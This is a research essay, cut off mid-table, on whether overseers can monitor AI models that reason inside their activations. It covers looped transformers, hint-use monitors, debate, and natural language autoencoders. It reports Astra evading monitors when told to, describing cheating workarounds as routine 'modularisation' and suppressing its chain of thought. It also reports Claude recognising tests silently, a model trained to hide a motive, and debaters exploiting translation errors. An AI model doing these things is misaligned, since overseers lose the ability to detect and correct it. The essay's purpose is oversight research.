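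Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that he didn't deny using recurrence. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). The claim about depth comes from OpenAI, but the claim that Astra uses a loop comes from an unnamed source. Kahn and Understanding AI report the loop as fact. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, calls it a rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

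OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from what a model writes or from its activations. To test it, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, read the record of a task and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had changed its answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of text.

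Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when the two models' chains of thought were equally long. It remained in two tests, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reason in its chain of thought seemed independent of the change.

A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes some of this to flaws in the tests, but in two of the tests Astra's final answers did acknowledge the change to the prompt more often than Sol's, so a model can write down less of its reasoning without its answers becoming less open.

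The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. It expresses difficulty as a length of time, which was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than Sol at following instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, the prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to reason about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its chain of thought gave no indication of how it found the answer.

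OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain this greater control, but it doesn't make that claim about the fall in monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says the cause of the fall is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra evaded monitors more successfully than Sol when instructed to avoid detection, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better still in some tests.

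### Eight steps from four layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer passes its activations to the next and the last layer's output determines the next token. The model then starts again at the first layer to produce the following token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, an intermediate result has to get from the last layer back to the first, and an ordinary transformer can send it back only as a written token.

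The blog Astral Codex Ten explains looping with a network of four layers. Normally it would take four steps per token. Suppose instead that the output of layer 3 goes back to layer 2 until those two layers have run three times:

$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$$

The network now takes eight steps before writing each token. A network with eight separate layers would take as many steps and could store more knowledge, because each layer would have its own settings. The looped network needs less memory, so it costs less to run. In both networks, information from the top can still get back to the bottom only through the token written after the eighth step.

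Other designs replace the tokens in the intermediate steps with vectors. One problem in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) is to find how long John, who writes 20 pages a day, will take to write three 400-page books. A model that reasons in text writes 3 × 400 = 1,200, then 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60, then the answer. Models such as Coconut and CODI instead feed the vector from the last layer back into the first layer in place of a token. They repeat this a number of times, then write "The answer is 60".

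CODI uses one network as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the reasoning steps, and the student replaces them with vectors. Training pushes the student's activations just before the answer to match the teacher's. It can also adjust each vector directly to make it more useful to the next step. Text doesn't allow such fine adjustment, because changing a token means switching to a different one. Redwood Research considers training that adjusts vectors directly especially likely to make a model's intermediate results lose any meaning a person could recognise.

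### Counting the steps between words

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of calculations a system can carry out without passing through something readable. Redwood Research worked out a version that a developer can calculate before training begins. It counts operations that each combine two numbers into one. A written token ends the chain, provided the model first learned to use its tokens by imitating human text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and room for $n$ tokens of text, the depth is roughly

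$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\right),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Adding 8,192 numbers this way takes only 13 rounds.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

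| How the model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 8,600 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens, running all its layers twice for each | 17,200 |
| Passes 1,000 vectors from step to step | 8,600,000 |

Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. A looped model can therefore fall close to that range, while a large model built like Coconut would be far outside it.

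Depth limits how much a model can compute between words, but training also affects how much it does compute. Developers can train a model to compress several written steps into one pass through its layers without changing its depth, so Pachocki's figure is compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's result. The figure also compares Astra with GPT-4, so it can't be used to work out how much deeper Astra is than Sol, the model it replaced.

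### Is a short loop any different from more layers?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, was similarly alarmed. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies could copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

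Astral Codex Ten argues that looping a model's layers is no more alarming than adding enough new layers to give the same number of steps. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated the extra layers as a threat to oversight. If a harmful plan took 1,000 layers' worth of computation to devise, a model with 100 layers would have to write down partial results about nine times along the way. Running those layers twice would reduce that to about four times, and a monitor could still read what the model wrote. Looping the layers ten times would remove the need to write, but so would building 1,000 separate layers.

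This seems right for a model that only doubles its depth. It is less reassuring about later models, because a developer can deepen a looped model by running the loop more times, without finding memory for more separate layers. Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers don't loop their models indefinitely. Each extra loop uses computing power that could go toward writing more tokens, and at some point longer reasoning in text is the better use. Models also learn to reason in text partly by reading human reasoning, and they have no such examples of reasoning in vectors. Both reasons depend on current computing constraints and training methods, which could change. Ferreira and colleagues tested small models on school mathematics. A model that wrote out its steps solved 61.9%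 of problems, CODI, which reasons in vectors, solved 55.5%, and a model that answered immediately solved 25.5%. Reasoning in vectors already provided most of the benefit of written steps, though the problems were easy and CODI had a written chain of thought to learn from.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a joint letter, they wrote that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading" and that companies relying on it should not make changes that reduce it further. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for raising the issue. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing them over their safety concerns. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI writes that it evaluates monitorability during training and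 before deployment.

### Catching a model that uses a hint

Ferreira and colleagues tested how much worse a monitor performs when a model reasons in vectors instead of text. The monitor had to detect whether the model relied on a hint. They gave the model each question twice, once alone and once with a remark from the user such as "I think the answer is 60". The model counted as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match the remark. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, and because the hint was always correct, it couldn't succeed by looking for wrong answers.

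All the models came from one small language model with a billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning steps, while CODI and a variant called SIM-CoT passed vectors instead. Some of the models hardly used hints, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them further until they did.

They then compared two main kinds of monitor. A reader is a language model trained to detect hint use from the text, which for CODI and SIM-CoT was only the final answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on the monitored model's activations as it writes the answer. The scores below are the chance that a monitor rates a case of hint use as more suspicious than a case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All scores are from question sets the monitors had not trained on.

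| Model | Mathematics, reader | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, reader | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, written steps gave the reader an advantage because they often contradicted the answer. A model might calculate 50 and then answer 60, as the user had suggested. On the main set of mathematics problems, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model had used the hint and in 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, where a model can find a plausible reason for almost any option, the written reasons failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of hint cases, against 7% of the others. When the researchers forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint cases with reasoning from unrelated questions,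 the reader's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

They also tried turning the vectors back into text. One method, the logit lens, shows the words the model would produce from a vector if it had to write at that point. In mathematics, it often recovered numbers from the calculation, and a monitor reading them did about as well as one reading written steps. On common-sense questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT has its own decoder, trained to turn each vector into a written step, but on these questions every step it produced began with "People".

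Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on the task and on access to activations than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. The table supports this conclusion for mathematics, but the evidence is less clear for common-sense questions. On unfamiliar common-sense questions, the probe's score dropped by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, but only 0.05 for the model that wrote its steps. The study included no looped models and no models close to Astra's size.

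The probes also learned from examples already labelled as hint use or not, which an overseer may not have. An off-the-shelf language model with no such training scored 0.87 on the unfamiliar mathematics problems by reading the written steps. Someone reading a chain of thought may notice misconduct that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a developer has to think of the misconduct and collect examples of it before training a probe.

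### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

A chain of thought can also use words that have drifted from their ordinary meaning. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found odd vocabulary of this kind in 2025. Astral Codex Ten mentions models that mix English with Chinese and others that develop their own jargon. Astra shows a slight tendency towards such drift. In coding tasks where a model could cheat, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI calls Astra's wording more ambiguous but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

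Such drift does not increase depth as Redwood Research counts it, because the tokens started out with ordinary meanings. Depth does increase if a developer adds new tokens that never had ordinary meanings. A reader can often work out what a drifted word means by comparing the places where it occurs, but has no similar way to interpret a vector of several thousand numbers. But a drifted word is easier to misread, because a reader who sees "modularisation" may well assume it has its usual meaning, while nobody would think they had understood a vector by looking at it.

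Debate gives some protection against words drifting from their usual meanings in the arguments. A debater will have trouble persuading a judge who misunderstands its words, and its opponent can point out the odd usage. The chain of thought behind an argument has no similar protection, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

### Astra as a debater

Astra still answers in English, so debate and prover–verifier games can run on it unchanged, as long as a prover includes its worked solution in the answer. But if Astra's chain of thought is empty, the judge loses a second source to check the argument against. For example, a debater might blame neglected maintenance for an unsafe bridge using only true statements. A chain of thought might show the debater looking for signs of bad maintenance and passing over equally good evidence of other faults, but without one the judge sees only the facts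 the debater selected.

How much a judge loses when reasoning is not written down probably depends on the question. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, written steps exposed hint use mainly in mathematics, where a judge could have checked the solution directly. They helped much less on common-sense questions, where a judge has fewer other ways to find a flaw. That would make the loss smaller than it first appears, but the result comes from tiny models and a single behaviour. In OpenAI's tests on full-sized models, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers.

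The loss also affects Buhl and colleagues' safety case, which assumes that the debaters did not hold back during training. OpenAI points out that it is often impossible to tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability, and that the chain of thought can help distinguish the two. A company that trained Astra to debate would have less evidence that it had not held back, even if every debate followed the rules.

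Some protocols need written reasoning as well as an answer in English. Doubly-efficient debate requires every step to be written down, so Astra would have to reconstruct any steps it had carried out in its activations. If Kim and Lee's translator received only "The answer is 60", it would have to solve the problem itself before it could explain the answer.

If each debater could see the other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggest, the judge would have a new second source of information. A probe could supply part of it by indicating that the opponent had probably relied on a hint, but the opponent would have no statement to answer. Someone would first have to put the activations into words, which is the purpose of natural language autoencoders.

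## Translating a model's activations into English

Two language models can debate without exchanging a single sentence. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, had models send each other vectors instead, using a method called CIPHER. Before writing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. It then picks one, and the rest of this information is lost. In one of their examples, a model wrote 9 where the right digit was 6, so the other debater never learned that 6 had also been a candidate. CIPHER skips the choice. Every token has an embedding, a vector $e_i$ that stands for it inside the model, and the model sends the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities $p_i$:

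$$\bar{e} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i.$$

The other models take this vector directly as input, so all the models must divide text into the same tokens. On five sets of reasoning problems, CIPHER improved accuracy by 0.5% to 5.0% over debate in text.

These debates have no judge and no opposing sides. The models revise their answers after receiving each other's and usually end up agreeing, so the experiment doesn't show what a judge could do with the vectors. Pham and colleagues point out that a person can still read a message by replacing each vector with the nearest token. But if a model is 55% sure of 9 and 45% sure of 6, the nearest token is probably 9. The readable version then omits the second candidate, which CIPHER was meant to preserve.

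### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

CIPHER's vectors stay close to words because they are averages of word vectors, but networks that develop their own signals from scratch have no such link. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies such networks. In one of its games, two cars that can't see each other exchange vectors to avoid colliding as they cross an intersection. A vector might encode the car's exact position or only the fact that it is entering the intersection. There is no dictionary for these vectors, and a person driving the same car might choose to say something else entirely.

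Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker sees and $x_b$ what the listener sees. A message $z$ then produces the belief $\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$, a probability for each situation the speaker might be in. The best translation of $z$ is the human phrase $z'$ with the smallest value of

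$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The average is over the situations in which the messages occur. To estimate the beliefs that human phrases produce, the method needs transcripts of people playing the same game in words.

The tests used the driving game and two games in which a speaker picks out one picture for a listener. In a game with photographs of birds, the translations suggested that the network told birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour. Matching beliefs worked better than a conventional machine-translation criterion for letting speakers of the two languages cooperate and for predicting what the network had seen.

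The method also guarantees that translation lowers the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ if $q$ is at most $D$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the best action given its belief. With $D = 0.005$, the loss is at most 0.1, but with $D = 0.5$ the bound is 1, so the whole reward could be lost. The guarantee assumes that the players share a reward, whereas a debater may gain by misleading the judge.

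A translator could instead choose whatever phrase makes the listener act correctly. Andreas and colleagues use an example to explain why they rejected this approach. There are three shapes, one with few sides and two with many, and the listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The speaker's word means "hexagon", and the hexagon is large, but the listener's language has only "few" and "many". "Many" is accurate, but it also describes the small many-sided shape, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. "Few" leads the listener to pull the right lever by giving it a false belief about the shape. A translation can therefore produce the right action while misstating what the speaker meant, just as Kim and Lee's translator can keep a solver's answer and invent new reasons for it.

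The researchers could compare beliefs because they had designed the games and knew what each speaker could see. Nobody has a list of everything an activation in a large language model might represent. Later methods therefore train language models to describe activations directly. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA and Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, for instance because an instruction in the prompt supplied them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this limits training to facts researchers can label. Their own method, developed at Anthropic and published in May 2026, needs no such labels.

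### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of that model, receives $h$ in its prompt at a place where a token's embedding would normally go. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
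3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the chosen one, reads only the explanation and produces its own vector $\hat{h}(z)$.
4. The verbalizer earns more reward the smaller the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$, and training adjusts the reconstructor to make the same distance smaller.

The researchers scale the vectors to the same length, so only their direction counts. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation exactly. Their autoencoders for three versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

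This reward doesn't require the explanations to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would attend to while reading a given text. They then penalized the verbalizer for moving far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

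### What the audits found

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language might not be English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

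They also tested whether changing an explanation would change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the explanation had picked up something that influenced the next line.

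For oversight, the most useful explanations would reveal what a model leaves out of its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, that Claude recognised it was being tested. In the coding test, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making test prompts more realistic, which should lower it. It fell or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the measure would have moved in the same way if the activations encoded only how artificial a prompt looked. The checks show that something in the activations distinguishes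 tests from real use, but it need not be a belief about being tested.

The strongest evidence comes from an auditing game in which the researchers knew the right answer. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. It did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and had learned to hide the reason. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoder, it failed in at least 85% of attempts, so a judge who found nothing suspicious in the explanations would have little reason to conclude that a debater was hiding nothing.

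### Why a false explanation can earn full reward

The explanations also contain confabulations, details that the activations do not support. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text said the performer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. In explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of these claims could still describe something in the activation, such as the model's prediction of the next word, so the figure does not directly measure how often the explanations misdescribe the model.

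Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during their training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, confabulation and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved.

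Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder can distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. The test treated the verbalizer's own explanation as the true account. The reconstructor stood in for a human judge. It turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the real activation won. This gives the reconstructor an advantage over a human judge, who never sees the activation.

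This account beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against false versions of itself, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model wrote the false versions by changing one, two or four claims and leaving almost every other word alone, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". When one claim was false, the original won 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), which is compatible with chance.

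The size of the reconstruction errors helps explain why. The reconstructor's vector already points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. On average, changes to the explanation increased that error by these amounts:

| Change to the explanation | Additional error |
|---|---|
| One claim becomes false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, with every claim still true | 1.78 degrees |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

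A harmless paraphrase lowered the reward about thirty times as much as a false claim did. The reward strongly trains the verbalizer to convey which conversation an activation came from, but barely trains it to get any individual detail right.

The problem would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "copyright" for every conversation about trademarks and "trademark" for every conversation about copyright. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's text, so it would learn the swapped meanings and recover the activations just as well. Starting both networks from English makes such a complete swap unlikely, but the reward doesn't prevent it. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that a successful reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

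Zhang and Turner ran an experiment, described by Denamganaï, that comes close to this imagined swap. They deliberately started one autoencoder with implausible explanations. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that an explanation was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He likewise took this as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the explanations were good.

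Denamganaï's paper, however, is a draft that tests only one autoencoder, for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and it assumes that the verbalizer's explanations are true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model lacked support in the text or contradicted it. Many of the rival explanations may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case no judge should have preferred the original, and that alone would push the results towards 50%. The measured errors are more informative because they show that changing a claim barely affects the reconstruction, whichever version is true.

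### Two attempts at repair

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that the reconstructor makes a single guess. If an explanation fits several possible activations, the best guess lies in the direction of their average, and an explanation that narrows the possibilities without moving the average earns nothing extra. Take four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero. An explanation that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero. For vectors of length one with average $\mu$, the smallest expected error is

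$$2 - 2\|\mu\|,$$

which is 2 both with the explanation and without it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has it use the explanation to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between up and right, an explanation that excludes up is enough to show that the original pointed right, and the verbalizer gets more reward. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

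| Model | Anthropic's release | Original method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations stayed about as useful for answering questions about the source text. But even in the best case, three in five claims lacked support. Computing the new reward still doesn't involve checking any claim against the text. Another language model did all the scoring.

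In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the new verbalizer outperformed the original on most of their tests.

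The timing of this extra reward affected the results. Applying it throughout training led the verbalizer to avoid mistakes by becoming vague. One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. A verbalizer trained with the original method placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while one trained with the extra reward from the start described an event in a "likely university setting".

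Neither more training nor a better design helped determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, a task that matters for oversight. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. On two other tasks, scores fell with longer training even though the reconstructions kept improving. One was describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem without writing any steps.

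The language model that assigns the factuality reward can check claims about the source text and how it is likely to continue. It is instructed to ignore claims about the inner state of the model being explained, because it can't verify them. But an overseer who wanted to know why that model gave an answer would be relying on those claims.

### Translators that learn what people believe

In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check its answer. Suppose a model examines photographs and sensor readings and predicts which bridges will fail. Engineers train a translator to turn the model's activations into a statement about each bridge's condition, using bridges they have already inspected. The translator could learn to report what the model has detected, or it could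 learn to predict what an engineer would conclude from the same photographs.

Both strategies give the same statements and receive the same reward on every bridge where the engineers are right. When the model detects a crack that the engineers would miss, the first translator reports it, while the second describes the bridge as sound, as an engineer would. More training examples of the same kind don't help, because the engineers' conclusions are treated as the correct answers. If engineers wrongly labelled some cracked bridges as sound, training would even favour the second strategy.

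Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem, because after the initial training their reward no longer depends on what a person or another model would say. If a hidden crack affects the activation, mentioning it may improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might therefore report honestly even when the model it describes would lie. But when a true account and a merely plausible one get nearly the same reward, the verbalizer will probably give the one its initial training favors. That training used Claude's guesses, based on the text alone, about what a model would be thinking.

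Denamganaï cites a study by Li and colleagues in which translators' descriptions often reflected their own knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model they were describing. The same study found that a system given only the transcript could solve existing translator tests, so good scores on those tests don't show that a translator has extracted anything from the activations.

A better test needs an internal state that researchers know about and the transcript doesn't reveal. Denamganaï proposes adding a vector that pushes a model towards a persona while leaving the conversation unchanged. Someone who reads only the conversation then has to guess the persona, so anyone who does better than chance must have learned something from the activations. In Anthropic's auditing game, researchers similarly trained a model to have a known motive.

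Bazzani and Mossing instead used facts about a text that a model picks up but can't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Translation can thus recover information that a model doesn't report when asked. The researchers could confirm this because the authors' ages and native languages were on record, but no such record exists of what a model intends.

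### What a translator may leave out

Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how much this limits their autoencoders, but it wasn't an obstacle in their audits.

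A verbalizer can miss a fact that words could express. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the original kind of verbalizer found the secret more reliably in an early layer than in layer 24, the only layer it had been trained on. It could express these words but had been reading the wrong layer. In the auditing game, too, an autoencoder for a later layer named specific biases of the model but not the motive behind them. Information can also bypass the activation that the verbalizer reads, because later tokens can draw on other parts of the network.

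Reading more activations would close some of these gaps, but the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An overseer therefore has to choose which activations to read, and can't tell from an explanation that omits a motive whether the motive was absent, encoded elsewhere or never put into words.

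### One wrong translation in a thousand steps

Debate could reduce the amount of translation needed, since the judge needs translations only of the steps in dispute. But it allows an opponent to choose which translations the judge reads. Suppose a model works through 1,024 steps in its activations, and a translator can put each step into English. Alice honestly defends the result, and Bob wants the judge to reject it. As in the prime-counting debate, Bob picks the half he claims contains an error each time. After ten halvings, one step remains, and the judge reads its translation.

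If the translator gets 1% of steps wrong, about ten of the 1,024 translations are wrong. Picking a step at random, Bob would land on one of these about once in a hundred debates. But if he can run the translator himself, he can look for a correct step whose translation appears false and lead the debate there. He needs only one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,024 translations are right is

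$$0.99^{1024} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 30,000. A dishonest Alice could use the same weakness by placing a real error where the translation would make it look correct.

Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a translator in a debate. A translator that is right 99% of the time could make the honest side lose almost every debate if the opponent can find its mistakes. To have a 90% chance of translating 1,024 steps without an error, it could make no more than about one error in 10,000 steps.

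Translating each step several times and taking the majority might help. If three independent translations of a step each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the expected number of wrong steps falls from ten to 0.3. But translations from the same network are unlikely to be independent. If the verbalizer tends to confuse trademarks with copyright, it may make the same mistake all three times. An argument that still holds when a few of its steps are wrong would offer better protection, provided the protocol doesn't let a single step decide the outcome.

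A natural language autoencoder also needs a language model to start from. Its verbalizer and reconstructor both begin as copies of the model they explain, so they can already process English and the kind of activations they have to translate. A copy of a chess engine could process the right activations but couldn't describe them in English, so the method doesn't carry over to a system without language. Andreas and colleagues' approach works without a copy of the system, but it requires people who play the same game and talk about what they see.

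## Systems that never learned a language: chess engines and world models

A chess engine has no language, but its activations may contain ideas that even the best players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in the self-taught program AlphaZero. They then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, using only chess positions and AlphaZero's moves.

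Chess players already had names for some of what AlphaZero learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. An overseer could describe that part of its play in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues were looking for the ideas that players have no term for.

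### Finding ideas that players have no name for

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that tries out continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compare the continuation AlphaZero prefers with a worse one that it also examined. If a single idea explains the preference, some pattern in the activations should be stronger along the preferred line. They look for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

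$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every move } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along the worse one. For ideas about what to avoid, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

Researchers looked for ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. An idea that distinguishes them is probably not simple.

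Most of the vectors were not useful, some because they represented familiar ideas and others because they fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from them. They collected positions that matched a vector and picked an earlier version that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its results with those of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

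A second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in each set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately than the human patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The filter detects ideas that are missing from human games, which may include some that players understand but rarely get to use.

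### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. The players then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
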